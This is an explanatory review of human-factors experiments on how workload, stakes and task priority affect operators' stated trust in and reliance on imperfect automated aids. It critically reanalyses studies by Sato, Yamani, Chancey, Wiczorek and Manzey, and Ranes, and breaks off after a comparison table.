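# Trust in AI decision aids under heavy workload and high stakes

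## Decision aids in busy and dangerous work

A decision aid is a system that alerts, diagnoses or recommends while a person keeps the decision. Pilots have aids that warn of engine faults, radiologists have software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, and the staff of power plants and computer networks have alarm systems that pick a few signals out of thousands. All of these systems make mistakes. Their users are usually busy with other tasks, and a mistake that nobody catches can have serious consequences. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, want to know how much operators trust these aids, how much they rely on them, and whether pressure changes either.

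In a laboratory version of the problem, an operator uses a joystick to keep a circular target inside a dotted square on a computer screen. The target keeps drifting away from the centre, much as an aircraft drifts off its route. To the left of the target, four gauges show the temperature and pressure of two engines. Their pointers move up and down constantly, and occasionally one strays from the middle, which means something has gone wrong. Above the gauges, a green box indicates "normal" and a red one lights up when an automatic monitor registers a fault. The operator cannot study the gauges and steer at the same time, so the red light is there to alert her to check them.

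Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high‑workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, had forty volunteers respond to a monitor that used a red light to warn of faults in four gauges. The light came on twenty times in each 20-minute block. Fourteen warnings were hits, meaning that a gauge had strayed, and six were false alarms, with all four gauges in order. There were no misses, or faults without a warning. The monitor's reliability, the share of cases in which it was right, was therefore 14 out of 20, or 70%. The volunteers knew that the monitor was imperfect but not how reliable it was. After a hit they had to cancel the warning, reset the monitor and select the faulty gauge, but after a false alarm they only had to reset the monitor. The light looked the same in both cases, so they had to check the gauges to know which response was correct.

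A single reliability figure does not show which kind of error an aid makes. An aid with fourteen hits and six misses would also score 70%, but it would call for the opposite habits. The operator could act on every red light without hesitation, but she would have to keep scanning the gauges while the box stayed green. Sato and colleagues left misses out because an earlier experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues had found no difference in performance or trust between the two kinds of error. The figure also depends on what counts as a case. The 70% covers only the twenty warnings. The box was also correctly green between warnings, and counting those periods would make the figure much higher.

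### From showing to recommending

Some aids replace far more of the operator's thinking than a warning light does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions that machines can take over into four classes, which later researchers usually treat as stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. An aid that monitors engines might, at the first stage, highlight the gauge that has moved the most. At the second, it would combine the readings and conclude that the left engine is overheating. At the third, it would recommend throttling that engine back, and at the fourth, it would throttle the engine back itself. An aid that leaves the decision to a person stops before the fourth stage.

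The stage matters because it changes how much extra work checking takes. An operator with a filtered display has to read it to decide anything, so she may notice something odd as she reads. If the aid gives her a recommendation, she can accept it with one press of a button. Looking at the raw information then becomes a separate task, which takes time and changes nothing when the aid is right. The red light in the experiment still makes the operator look, because she has to find out which gauge has strayed. If a message named the gauge and the button to press, she could act without looking. Saving that effort is a large part of what makes a recommending aid attractive, but it can also let wrong recommendations through and let complacency, checking an aid less than its error rate warrants, take hold. A filtered display has its own weakness, because an operator can read every item on it carefully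 and still not know what the filter left out.

Outside the laboratory, people have both relied on automation where it was inappropriate and rejected automation that would have helped. In *Trust in automation*, a widely cited review, Lee and See (2004) use the established terms misuse and disuse for these failures. They describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also mention the pilots of an Airbus A320 who did not take manual control while the autopilot flew the aircraft into a crash. Both systems acted rather than merely advised, which puts them at the far end of the four stages, but the human part of the failure is the same, in that people who could have checked or stepped in did not. As an example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected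 automated controllers and so put the benefits of automation at risk. An account of trust under pressure has to cover both failures, since a change that reduces disuse may well lead to misuse.

Many newer aids are artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) notes that AI recommendations may now influence time-sensitive decisions about diagnosis, triage and the choice of treatment. Much of the basic research on trust in automation, it adds, used structured tasks with fairly stable feedback, whereas AI systems often give probabilistic or generated answers that users must reconcile with a clinician's guidance or their own experience. These answers can also be harder to check. In the engine task, the operator can tell whether the red light is right by glancing at the gauges, but a doctor who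 doubts a suggested diagnosis may need further tests, or weeks, to find out. Results from the engine task therefore apply most safely to aids whose advice the operator can verify quickly.

### Task load and workload

The Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB) is a NASA computer task in which people do up to four flight-like tasks at once: steering, monitoring gauges, managing fuel and communicating. Because the MATB does not imitate any particular aircraft, it is quick to learn (Sato and colleagues gave their volunteers a five-minute practice block), and researchers can set the pace of events and the aid's error rate exactly. This design also means that most findings from the MATB come from people who have never flown. Sato and colleagues tested undergraduates and recommend that later studies use expert pilots.

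Task load is the demand that a situation imposes, such as the number, pace or difficulty of tasks, while workload is the demand that the operator experiences. Experimenters can set task load directly, but they can only measure workload, usually by asking the operator. Sato and colleagues set task load by varying the frequency of the force that pushed the target off centre. It was 0.06 hertz in the easy condition (about one cycle every seventeen seconds) and 0.12 hertz in the hard one (about one every eight seconds).

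The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. Despite its name, it records what the operator felt, not what the task contained. People rate mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, performance and frustration. In this study, each of the six items had a 21-point scale from very low to very high, so totals could range from 6 to 126.

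Doubling the frequency hardly changed the ratings. The average total was 49.8 in the easy condition and 51.7 in the hard one, and the statistical test favoured "no difference" by about three to one. Both averages are below 66, the midpoint of the scale. The midpoint is not a threshold for overload, but by their own account the participants were not struggling. The harder steering did have some effect on where they looked. Of the eye movements that started in the gauges' part of the screen, the proportion that went back to the steering task was 0.46 under high load and 0.41 under low load. Sato and colleagues suggest that faster drift demanded more manual control than attention. The title of their paper refers to "high‑workload" scenarios, but they varied task load, and workload stayed about the same.

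Identical demands may also exhaust a novice and bore someone with a thousand hours of practice. An aid can relieve the operator of one task but add the task of monitoring the aid. Parasuraman and colleagues make the general point that automation changes human activity instead of simply replacing it, and can impose new demands for coordination. A questionnaire can also miss brief changes in workload. The volunteers filled in the index at the end of each twenty-minute block, so half a minute of near panic could easily go unnoticed in the total. That half-minute may be the period of interest for an aid that matters mainly in emergencies.

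### Risk, stakes and the meaning of trust

Stakes are the size of the possible loss, while risk combines the size of that loss with its probability. An engine fire on an airliner has very high stakes but is unlikely on any one flight. A clerk who mistypes a harmless figure every hour is almost certain to cause some loss, but the stakes are low.

Researchers do not always distinguish "risk" from "stakes". Sato and colleagues told half of their volunteers that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, and called this group "high-risk". The threat, which was never carried out, made the consequences of failure worse but did not make engine faults or false alarms more frequent. In the terms just given, it raised the stakes, and it did so for the whole session rather than for the gauges alone. An extra laboratory session is also a mild penalty. Fike and colleagues reserve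 "high-stakes" for settings in which a wrong decision may cause material, financial or health-related harm, yet even among the six studies they reviewed, they found several in which the risk was part of the framing and had no real consequence.

Risk is also part of the definition of trust. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". In the engine task, the operator faces uncertainty because she does not know whether a particular red light is a hit, and so does not know what to do. She is vulnerable because she stands to lose something if she misjudges the light. If she had nothing to lose, a questionnaire about her trust would measure only her opinion of a light on a screen.

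Trust by definition involves some risk, because the question of trust arises only when a person has something to lose. The definition does not imply that more risk brings more trust. Experiments have to settle that, and people with more to lose could instead become warier. The definition does create a practical problem for experimenters. If participants have nothing to lose, the experiment may measure a lesser attitude than the trust of a pilot or a surgeon. A comparison between "no stakes" and "some stakes" may then compare two different attitudes rather than two levels of trust.

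### One claim or four

A recurring claim in this literature is that operators trust an imperfect aid more when they are busy and have much to lose. Sato and colleagues put a version of this claim in their title, and added that trust rises in this way regardless of the aid's true reliability. The claim is plausible because a person with too much to do needs help, and a person who fears the consequences of failure may be glad of any help. The opposite effect is about as plausible, because someone who is busy steering sees less of what the aid gets right, and someone who fears a serious error has a good reason to check the gauges herself.

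Part of the difficulty is that "trust" in the claim may mean an attitude, which researchers measure by questionnaire (stated trust), or behaviour that leans on the aid, such as accepting its advice or not checking it (reliance). "Pressure" may likewise mean load or stakes. Separating them gives four statements that an experiment can test:

- Higher load raises stated trust.
- Higher load raises reliance.
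- Higher stakes raise stated trust.
- Higher stakes raise reliance.

None of the four follows from another. A busy operator may accept every warning because she has no time to check it, even if her opinion of the aid stays the same or gets worse. Heavy workload can also reduce reliance without changing trust. Lee and See point out that operators sometimes lack the time to engage automation that they trust and intend to use. When the stakes are high, a radiologist may think well of her software and still read every scan twice.

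Each statement about load must also specify whether it means task load or workload, because the steering experiment changed one and barely changed the other. Sato and colleagues' title claim is, strictly, that trust rises when load and stakes are high together. This could be true even if neither had any effect alone, and only an experiment that varies both can test it. The evidence on the four statements differs in both amount and direction, so a finding that supports one cannot be used as support for the other three.

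## Trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour

*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that stated trust and reliance generally rise and fall together, but that the strength of the link varies widely. The strength found in any one study depends partly on how the researchers measured trust and reliance.

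### Asking people

Many researchers measure trust with a twelve-item checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate statements about "the system" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), so raw totals run from 12 to 84. Five statements express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Most of the other seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable". Researchers can score distrust separately, or reverse the scores on those five items and add up all twelve. Jian and colleagues built the list by collecting and comparing words that people associate with trust and distrust, rather than starting from a theory of trust.

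The main alternative does have a theory behind it. It comes from Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, an article they wrote with Bliss and Yamani and which later papers usually date to 2017, its year in print. They adapted an older questionnaire about trust in computers to fit Lee and See's view that trust draws on three kinds of information. Thirteen statements, each rated from 1 to 12, fall into three parts:

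- Performance, or what the aid does (five items): "The automated aid's advice reliably helps me perform well."
- Process, or how it works (five items): "I understand how the automated aid will help me perform well."
- Purpose, or why its designers built it (three items): people rate whether they believe its advice "even when I don't know for certain that it is correct".

The purpose items fit their label loosely, and "faith" would describe them better. None of them mentions designers or their intentions, and all three are about whether a person would go along with the aid when she lacks evidence that it is right.

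The two scales can produce different results for the same aid. In *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) gave both scales to the same 34 people after they had worked with a red-light monitor like the one in the engine task. Harder steering lowered the performance and process scores on the Chancey scale, while the Jian totals showed no clear change. But the Jian data favoured "no effect" by about two to one at most, which is too little evidence to say that the scales contradict each other.

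Sato and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the scales' different origins, and cite their own preliminary work suggesting that the two measure separate things. The wording suggests a more specific reason, since every item on the Chancey scale mentions performing well and none on the Jian scale does. An operator who has just spent twenty minutes performing badly at the joystick may therefore rate the aid lower on the Chancey scale, whether or not the aid was to blame. The Jian scale also has items that a warning light can hardly affect. Few people will find a red box more "deceptive" or "underhanded" because the steering got harder. Ratings of another item, "I am familiar with the system", are likely to rise with practice even if the aid is poor.

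### Watching what they do

The simplest behavioural measure is compliance, the share of alerts, prompts or recommendations on which a person acts. It needs a comparison with what people do unaided, because they would have taken some of those actions anyway. An engineer who has already noticed a leaking valve will close it whether or not an alarm sounds. If the system can take over a whole task, researchers can also count how often people hand it over unprompted, known as delegation, and record how long the automation stays on.

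Checking can be measured directly if the raw information sits behind buttons or in separate windows. If an engineer needs four readings to confirm a diagnosis and opens one, she has checked 25% of the relevant data. This percentage does not measure whether she took in what she opened, and a low one may be sensible if the aid is nearly always right.

For numerical judgements, such as a drug dose or the flying time left in a tank, researchers can measure how far advice moves a person. She gives a first estimate, sees the aid's figure and then gives a final answer:

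weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If she first estimates 40 minutes of fuel, the aid's figure is 60 and she settles on 50, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, because she moved halfway to the aid's figure. A weight of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the aid's. The weight is below 0 when people move away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it.

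The formula works poorly when the first estimate and the advice are close. With a first estimate of 58, advice of 60 and a final answer of 57, the weight is −0.5, which suggests a firm rejection although she changed her estimate by only one minute. If she and the aid agree from the start, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. The weight also doesn't show why she changed her estimate. With a weight of 0.5, she may have split the difference out of habit, or looked at the gauge again and found that it read 50.

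A more serious limitation is that weight of advice is a poor measure of automation bias, which arises when an aid replaces a person's own search. To calculate a weight of advice, the experimenter has to make participants form an estimate before they see the aid's, a step that a busy operator might skip. The measure is therefore good for studying how people combine two opinions, once they have been made to form their own.

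Two papers can both report an effect on "reliance" but refer to different behaviours, because researchers define the word differently. All the measures just described capture reliance in the broad sense. Researchers who study alarms, including Chancey and Handley, often use the word only for taking no action while the aid is silent, and contrast it with compliance. Others use it for the length of time that automation stays on.

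### Seventeen Army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) compared attitude with behaviour in 17 active-duty aviators. The aviators, 16 of them men, had an average of about 2,190 flight hours. The report, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, was written for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory and is numbered 2026-01 and dated November 2025.

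Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes on the Army's version of the MATB, with all four tasks running at once. An on-screen panel let them hand any task to automation at any time, and a prompt to do so appeared when their performance on a task fell below a set level. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. It went further than a decision aid because it carried out the task itself. The prompt, which the aviator could accept or ignore, is the part of the system most like advice.

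Before the trials, the aviators filled in a six-item questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation. They rated their workload on a sliding scale during the trials and completed the Jian checklist after each one. Ranes and colleagues recorded compliance (switching the automation on after a prompt), delegation (switching it on without one) and the total time it was on, which they call reliance.

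Neither trust questionnaire significantly predicted any of the three behaviours. Every p-value, the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance alone, was at least 0.38, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Scores on the two questionnaires were related, as aviators with a stronger general tendency to trust also gave higher ratings after the trials (p = 0.047). *Can I get a second opinion?*, a study of a medical screening task, reports a similar pattern, in which users' characteristics predicted their attitudes towards the aid but did not significantly predict whether they used it.

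The kind of task mattered much more to the aviators. Across 68 trials (17 people, four trials each), they delegated fuel management at least once in 59 trials and steering in 51, but communications in only 25 and gauge monitoring in 24. Fuel and steering need continual adjustment, so handing them over saves more work.

Aviators' average workload rating was higher when they followed prompts (20.8) than when they did not (15.9, p < 0.001). A second analysis, suited to outcomes that vary little, gave weaker support for this link (p = 0.036). Reliability made no significant difference to how much aviators used the automation. Having the automation on for ten percentage points more of the time was associated with a task score about one point higher. Using it did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because the aviators were still monitoring the tasks they had handed over.

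Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between belief and behaviour, and that questionnaires alone cannot predict how aviators will use automation. The second claim is safer than the first. With 17 participants, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant. If the true correlation between trust and use were 0.35, a respectable figure in this field, a study of this size would detect it only a little more than a quarter of the time. Repeated trials help somewhat with the checklist, which each aviator completed four times, but not with the general questionnaire, which each completed once. The result is compatible with either no link or a moderate one. The checklist also came after each trial, so it recorded what the aviators thought after using the automation and could not strictly predict that use.

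The finding on workload has a different weakness. Workload helped determine when prompts appeared, because they appeared when performance dipped, which is most likely when a task is hard. An aviator may have accepted a prompt because she felt overloaded, or because she saw that her fuel tanks were running low and she needed help with them. The design cannot separate these two reasons. A cleaner experiment would issue prompts at random moments in easy and hard periods and compare how often people accept them.

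The same problem affects a comparison that the researchers treat as evidence for the value of control. Delegation added more to the time automation stayed on than compliance did (coefficients of 0.309 and 0.193), and they suggest this is because people stick with automation they chose themselves. But prompts came only after performance had slipped, so automation that began with a prompt may have stayed on for less time just because it started later in the five minutes.

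Two of the null results also need careful interpretation. Five minutes gives aviators little time to notice that automation is right 70% of the time rather than 90%, and they cannot respond to a difference they have not noticed. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may instead have regarded both levels as good enough. They also found that task load had no significant effect on use, but they had varied mainly the order of difficulty. One sequence used levels 3, 9, 6, 9 and 3, and the other used 9, 3, 9, 6 and 9. If the segments were equally long, the averages were 6 and 7.2, a weak contrast between low and high load.

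Even if trust affects use, there is reason to expect only a loose connection between them. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Gao and Lee in which a person's preference for automation is her trust in it minus her confidence in doing the job herself. On a ten-point scale, a pilot who trusts the autopilot at 8 and herself at 9 will fly by hand, while a tired colleague who trusts it at 4 and himself at 2 will switch it on. Anyone who compared only their trust ratings would predict the reverse. Under this model, workload could also raise compliance without changing trust, because a person who is falling behind may lose confidence in herself without gaining any in the machine. That would fit the aviators' behaviour, although Ranes and colleagues did not measure self-confidence.

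### Does trust guide behaviour only when something is at stake?

Ranes and colleagues describe no penalty for doing badly, and some researchers would expect trust to matter little in such a setting. If following bad advice has no consequences, people can accept it without thinking well of the aid. When a mistake would do harm, they have to decide whether the aid deserves to be followed, so their opinion of it affects what they do. Chancey and Handley propose that trust affects behaviour only when people face an obvious choice about whether to depend on the aid and that choice involves some risk.

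Researchers test such ideas with mediation analysis, which splits an effect into steps. Suppose frequent false alarms lead people to ignore an alarm. If this effect runs through trust, false alarms should lower trust, and among people who have met equally many false alarms, those who trust the alarm less should ignore it more often. Multiplying the sizes of these two links gives the indirect effect, the part that runs through trust. The rest is the direct effect, which bypasses trust or runs through something that nobody measured.

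Chancey and Handley had 88 people fly a simulated aircraft while a signalling system that was 60% or 90% reliable alerted them to problems in a second task. For some people the system's errors were mostly false alarms, and for others mostly misses. Half were in a high-risk group and were told that poor performance would prolong the session without extra pay. False alarms reduced compliance, and trust mediated that effect. Misses reduced reliance in the narrow sense (people stopped taking silence as a sign that all was well), but the evidence favoured the conclusion that trust did not mediate this effect.

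The level of risk made a difference when the researchers analysed the parts of the trust scale separately. Purpose scores mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, and process scores mediated an effect on reliance, but only in the high-risk group. These results concern particular parts of the scale, so they are narrower than the summary other writers sometimes give, that trust was a mediator under high risk but not under low risk. Chancey's 2016 dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, appears to report the same experiment, with the same number of people and the same design, so the two reports should count as one piece of evidence.

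The other half of the argument rests on experiments that did not vary risk and in which trust seemed to play no part. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, asked 56 people to do two jobs in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals, which took some arithmetic, and decided whether to repair containers of the finished product, which arrived at 7.5 a minute. A red light signalled a bad container, but nobody could check whether the light was right. The five groups differed in the share of alarms that were true, which was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%.

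People responded to over 90% of the alarms when 70% or 90% of them were true. When fewer were true, their response rates roughly matched how reliable they thought the alarms were. Their stated trust, which they marked on a 20-centimetre line, was instead lowest in the group whose alarms were right half the time and somewhat higher in the groups whose alarms were nearly always wrong.

In the correlations Wiczorek and Manzey published, trust accounts for little of the effect of perceived reliability on response rate. Perceived reliability correlated with response rate at 0.65 and with trust at 0.30, and trust correlated with response rate at 0.35. With perceived reliability held constant, the link between trust and response rate shrinks to (0.35 − 0.65 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²), or about 0.17. The indirect effect through trust is therefore 0.30 × 0.17, or about 0.05, out of a total effect of 0.65.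 Wiczorek and Manzey infer that people were working out the most efficient strategy instead of acting on trust.

The trust ratings give a reason for doubt. The researchers acknowledge that people seem to have rated how predictable the alarm was. Someone who has learnt that the red light is nearly always wrong can be quite sure what it means, and give it a fair score for trust while ignoring it. A straight-line analysis of trust and response rate will miss a relationship of that shape. Participants' behaviour was not fully rational either. They gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one, so repairing gained points on average only if more than half of the alarms were true. In the 10% and 30% groups, the best policy under this scoring was to ignore every alarm, but people still answered some.

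Bustamante (2009) is the other study usually cited on this side. Wiczorek and Manzey report that he used structural equation models, which are used to test chains of cause and effect, and did not find much evidence that an alarm's characteristics influenced behaviour through trust. A clear contrast with the high-risk group would require him to have found no such evidence.

The chemical plant experiment probably had stakes as well. Participants received €7 for taking part and up to €8 more depending on their performance, so more than half of the maximum payment was at risk. That is arguably a more tangible loss than the threat of a longer session. If stakes were enough to make trust matter, trust should have mattered there. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the difference depends instead on whether people can compare alarms with the raw data, because those who cannot never come to understand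 how the system works and so have little on which to base trust.

An earlier experiment by one of the same researchers counts more directly against the claim, because it shows that trust can evidently guide behaviour when no one has announced a penalty. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, Chancey had 44 people do a flight task with a signalling system that was 60% or 90% reliable. The published summary mentions no manipulation of risk, yet trust partially mediated the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system, though not on how quickly they reacted. In a journal version with the same title, the trust questionnaire came halfway through the session, so trust was measured before the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

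The strict claim that trust guides behaviour only when something is at stake therefore goes beyond the evidence. The milder claim that stakes strengthen the connection is plausible, and one experiment with a direct comparison supports it. Comparing that experiment with those of Bustamante and of Wiczorek and Manzey adds little, because the studies also differed in their tasks, their trust scales and, at least in the plant study, whether checking was possible. A better test would vary stakes and access to the raw data within one experiment and check whether the path through trust differs significantly between the groups, because the path can be significant in one group and not in another without a significant difference between them.

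### Two operators

Suppose a network security analyst uses an aid that flags suspicious messages and recommends quarantining them. She has seen it make many mistakes and would give it a low score on any trust scale. But two hundred alerts arrive every hour and each takes five minutes to investigate, so she accepts every recommendation. A hospital pharmacist, meanwhile, uses software that recommends doses. He thinks it is excellent, but the hospital's rules require him to recalculate every dose by hand, and he does.

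The analyst behaves as if she trusts her aid completely and the pharmacist as if he doesn't trust his at all, but their questionnaire answers suggest the opposite. Neither is being inconsistent, because the analyst relies on her aid for lack of time and the pharmacist is following a rule.

In Gao and Lee's model, the analyst may accept the aid's verdicts even if she has little trust in it, provided she has even less confidence in getting through two hundred alerts unaided. Her acceptance then shows only that she prefers the aid's verdict to none when both options are poor. One could call that preference trust, but it does not show that she expects the aid to be right, which is what most people would take "trust" to mean and what items such as "The system is reliable" measure.

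An experimenter could find out why each person behaves as they do by removing the constraint. If the analyst starts to investigate when the alerts slow down, she already distrusted the aid and the pace had kept her from acting on it. If the pharmacist stops recalculating once the rule becomes optional, his checking depended on the rule. An employer will achieve little by training the analyst to expect the aid's errors, because she already does. She needs fewer alerts or more colleagues. The pharmacist's rule protects patients only while he actually recalculates each dose, and the log will record a check even if he starts signing off doses after a glance.

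## Does stated trust rise with workload and stakes?

The claim that trust rises under pressure comes from one of three linked experiments with the steering-and-gauges task. Yusuke Yamani, a psychologist at Old Dominion University, co-wrote the papers on all three, and each experiment used an automatic monitor that was 70% reliable. In the first experiment, harder steering lowered stated trust. In the second, harder steering appeared to raise stated trust among people who faced a penalty for doing badly and lower it among people who did not. In the third, it lowered one kind of trust, and only among people whose instructions let them steer less carefully.

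### When steering gets harder

Karpinsky, Chancey and colleagues (2018), in *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace*, tested the idea that busy operators distrust an aid and then monitor it poorly. Earlier researchers had mostly inferred this from whether people used the aid, so this study also recorded where people looked. Volunteers steered by hand, at two levels of difficulty, while an unreliable warning system helped them monitor gauges. When the steering was harder, they looked at the gauges less and trusted the warning system less. Trust fell on the performance and process parts of the trust scale (what the aid does and how it works) but not on the purpose part. The system was right equally often in both conditions, so a change in its reliability doesn't explain the drop in trust.

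Yamani's group attributes the drop to attention. Harder steering needs more frequent correction, so operators look at the gauges less. They therefore see less of what the warning system does, form a poorer picture of how well it works, and rate it lower. In his master's thesis, *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, Sato (2020) suggests that attentional tunnelling may play a part. This means staying on one task for longer than it needs, despite knowing the consequences of neglecting the others. He cites a 1980 study by Fischer and colleagues of pilots landing with a head-up display, which projects flight data onto the pilot's view ahead. These pilots were slower to notice an obstruction on the runway than pilots who used instruments lower in the cockpit, and a few never noticed it.

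In this account, looking affects trust, whereas the analysis published by Karpinsky and colleagues has trust affecting looking. In the first of their two experiments, trust mediated the effect of steering load on attention, which is consistent with operators losing confidence in the warning system and then neglecting it. The second experiment did not reproduce this mediation. Either order would lead to less looking and lower trust under high load, so the averages alone cannot show which comes first.

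### The experiment behind the claim

Karpinsky's volunteers faced no penalty for doing badly, so they may have neglected the gauges and therefore misjudged the warning system. In their 2019 paper, Sato and colleagues tested this possibility by repeating the experiment with forty volunteers and threatening half of them with an extra session if they did badly. The researchers expected harder steering to lower trust again in both groups, but by less in the threatened group.

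Technical problems with the eye tracker left 38 people to analyse, 19 in each group. Everyone steered for twenty minutes at each level of difficulty and filled in the trust questionnaire halfway through each block. The main result concerns the performance part of the questionnaire, which is scored from 5 to 60. The threatened group's average rose by 3.26 points, from 45.21 when steering was easy to 48.47 when it was hard, while the other group's fell by 3.47 points, from 46.31 to 42.84.

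Sato and colleagues assessed these differences with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times as probable the observed data are under a statistical model that includes an effect as under one that leaves it out. A factor of 1 favours neither model. A factor of 5 means the data are five times as probable under the model with the effect, and a factor of 0.2 means they are five times as probable under the model without it. The researchers follow a convention in which factors between 1 and 3 are "anecdotal" evidence, those between 3 and 10 "substantial" and those above 100 "decisive".

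The Bayes factor for an interaction, meaning that the effect of harder steering depends on the threat, was 4.60. Someone who had thought an interaction as likely as not should now put its probability at 4.60 / 5.60, or 82%. A more sceptical reader who had given it a 20% chance should now put it at about 53%, and so would still be unsure.

The interaction is the gap between a rise of 3.26 points in the threatened group and a fall of 3.47 in the other, which is 6.73 points. Because it combines both changes, it can be well supported even when neither change is, as happened here. The Bayes factor for the rise was 1.88, which would increase the probability of a rise from 50% to 65%. For the fall it was 0.75, which slightly favours no change. The data therefore give moderate support to the idea that the threat altered the effect of harder steering, but do not settle whether trust rose in one group,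 fell in the other, or both.

A conventional significance test gives stronger support for the rise in stated trust. The published statistics correspond to a p-value of about 0.035 for the threatened group, which many journals would accept as significant, and about 0.12 for the other group. The same data can produce a p-value of 0.035 and a Bayes factor of 1.88 because a result that would be unusual if there were no effect may be only slightly more probable if there is one.

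On the rest of the trust scale, process scores followed the same pattern with weaker support (a factor of 2.31 for the interaction), and purpose scores showed no clear effect in either direction.

### From the scores to the claim

To conclude from these scores that operators trust an imperfect aid more when they are busy and have much to lose, a reader has to accept five premises:

1. The faster drift made people busier in a way they could feel.
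2. The threat gave them something to lose.
3. Trust was higher when both pressures were present than when either was missing.
4. The increase did not depend on how reliable the aid was.
5. Working operators would respond as these volunteers did.

Workload ratings hardly changed, so there is little evidence that people felt busier when the steering was harder. They responded to true warnings about as quickly in both conditions. They made errors on 26% of true warnings when the steering was hard and 19% when it was easy, but the Bayes factor of 1.66 is only weak evidence of a difference. Sato and colleagues call this a failed manipulation of difficulty. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about trust under faster steering, but very little about trust under heavy workload.

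The threat was more successful. Before the main blocks, everyone rated the risk they faced on a scale from 5 to 60, and the average was 44.36 in the threatened group and 30.02 in the other. The Bayes factor for this difference was about 153, so people evidently took the threat seriously. But 30 is close to the middle of the scale, so the "low-risk" group also felt some risk. The threatened group stood to lose only time, which is a poor substitute for a crash or a missed tumour.

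The premise that trust was highest under both pressures together needs two comparisons. The first is between hard and easy steering within the threatened group, for which the evidence was 1.88. The second is between the two groups when steering was hard, where trust averaged 48.47 in the threatened group and 42.84 in the other. The abstract's statement that high risk "elevated trust in the high-load condition" depends on this second comparison, but the researchers report no separate test of it. As a rough estimate, the published statistics imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so a gap of at least 5.6 points between two groups of 19 people would arise by chance about one time in six.

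Neither workload nor risk had a demonstrable effect on performance trust by itself. Across both groups, performance trust averaged 45.7 when steering was hard and 45.8 when it was easy, and the evidence favoured no effect of workload by about four to one. Across both levels of difficulty, it averaged 46.8 in the high-risk group and 44.6 in the low-risk group. The evidence favoured no effect of risk by less than two to one, so the question is best treated as undecided. Sato and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that the high-risk group reported greater trust than the low-risk group, which goes beyond their analysis.

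The phrase "regardless of the true reliability" is also too strong. The monitor was 70% reliable throughout, so the experiment shows at most that ratings can change while reliability stays the same. It cannot show what would happen with an aid that is right 50% or 99% of the time. Aids in real use are probably nearer the top of that range. In *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a talk on later work by the same group, Yamani (2025) describes error rates of about 30% in previous experiments as unrealistically high.

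These results may not apply to working operators, because the volunteers were novices who first tried the task that day. A pilot who has used the same warning system for years has a settled opinion of it, which twenty minutes of harder steering might not change. She also has more to lose, which could make the effect of stakes larger or reverse it.

One small experiment suggests something much narrower. The effect of faster steering on people's ratings of a warning system's performance seems to have depended on whether they faced a penalty. Among those who did, the ratings probably rose a little. The rise was 3.26 points across five questions, or about two-thirds of a point per question on a 12-point scale.

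That is a weak basis for practical advice. Sato and colleagues suggest that training programmes could include elements of risk to "control and elevate user trust", but nearly a third of this monitor's warnings were false. Calibration is the match between trust in an aid and what the aid can do. Raising trust in this monitor would improve calibration only if people had trusted it too little, and the researchers did not test whether they had.

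### Three tasks and a change of priorities

In their 2022 experiment, Sato and colleagues looked again at why harder steering might lower trust. They suspected that people prioritize steering when it becomes difficult, and so neglect the gauges. If so, telling people which task to prioritize should change how steering difficulty affects trust.

They made the work much harder. Volunteers had to keep two fuel tanks topped up while steering and responding to the monitor, which now issued 28 true warnings and 12 false alarms in each twenty-minute block, twice as many as before. After practice, volunteers learnt how far they had typically let the target drift, and each received a personal goal. The "tracking priority" group was asked to steer one standard deviation more accurately than in practice. The "equal priority" group was allowed to steer one standard deviation less accurately, which freed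 some attention for the other two tasks. The second label is therefore misleading, because steering had a lower priority than in practice.

This time, workload clearly rose when the steering got harder. The average rating among the 34 participants in the analysis went from 66 to 77 out of 126, with a Bayes factor of 376. Performance trust fell from 45.53 to 40.41 in the equal priority group but stayed at 42.82 in the tracking priority group.

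| Experiment and group | Performance trust, easy steering | Performance trust, hard steering | Change | Bayes factor for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues, 2019, threatened with a repeat | 45.21 | 48.47 | +3.26 | 1.88 |
| Sato and colleagues, 2019, not threatened | 46.31 | 42.84 | −3.47 | 0.75 |
| Sato and colleagues, 2022, equal priority | 45.53 | 40.41 | −5.12 | 16.64 |
| Sato and colleagues, 2022, tracking priority | 42.82 | 42.82 | 0 | 0.25 |

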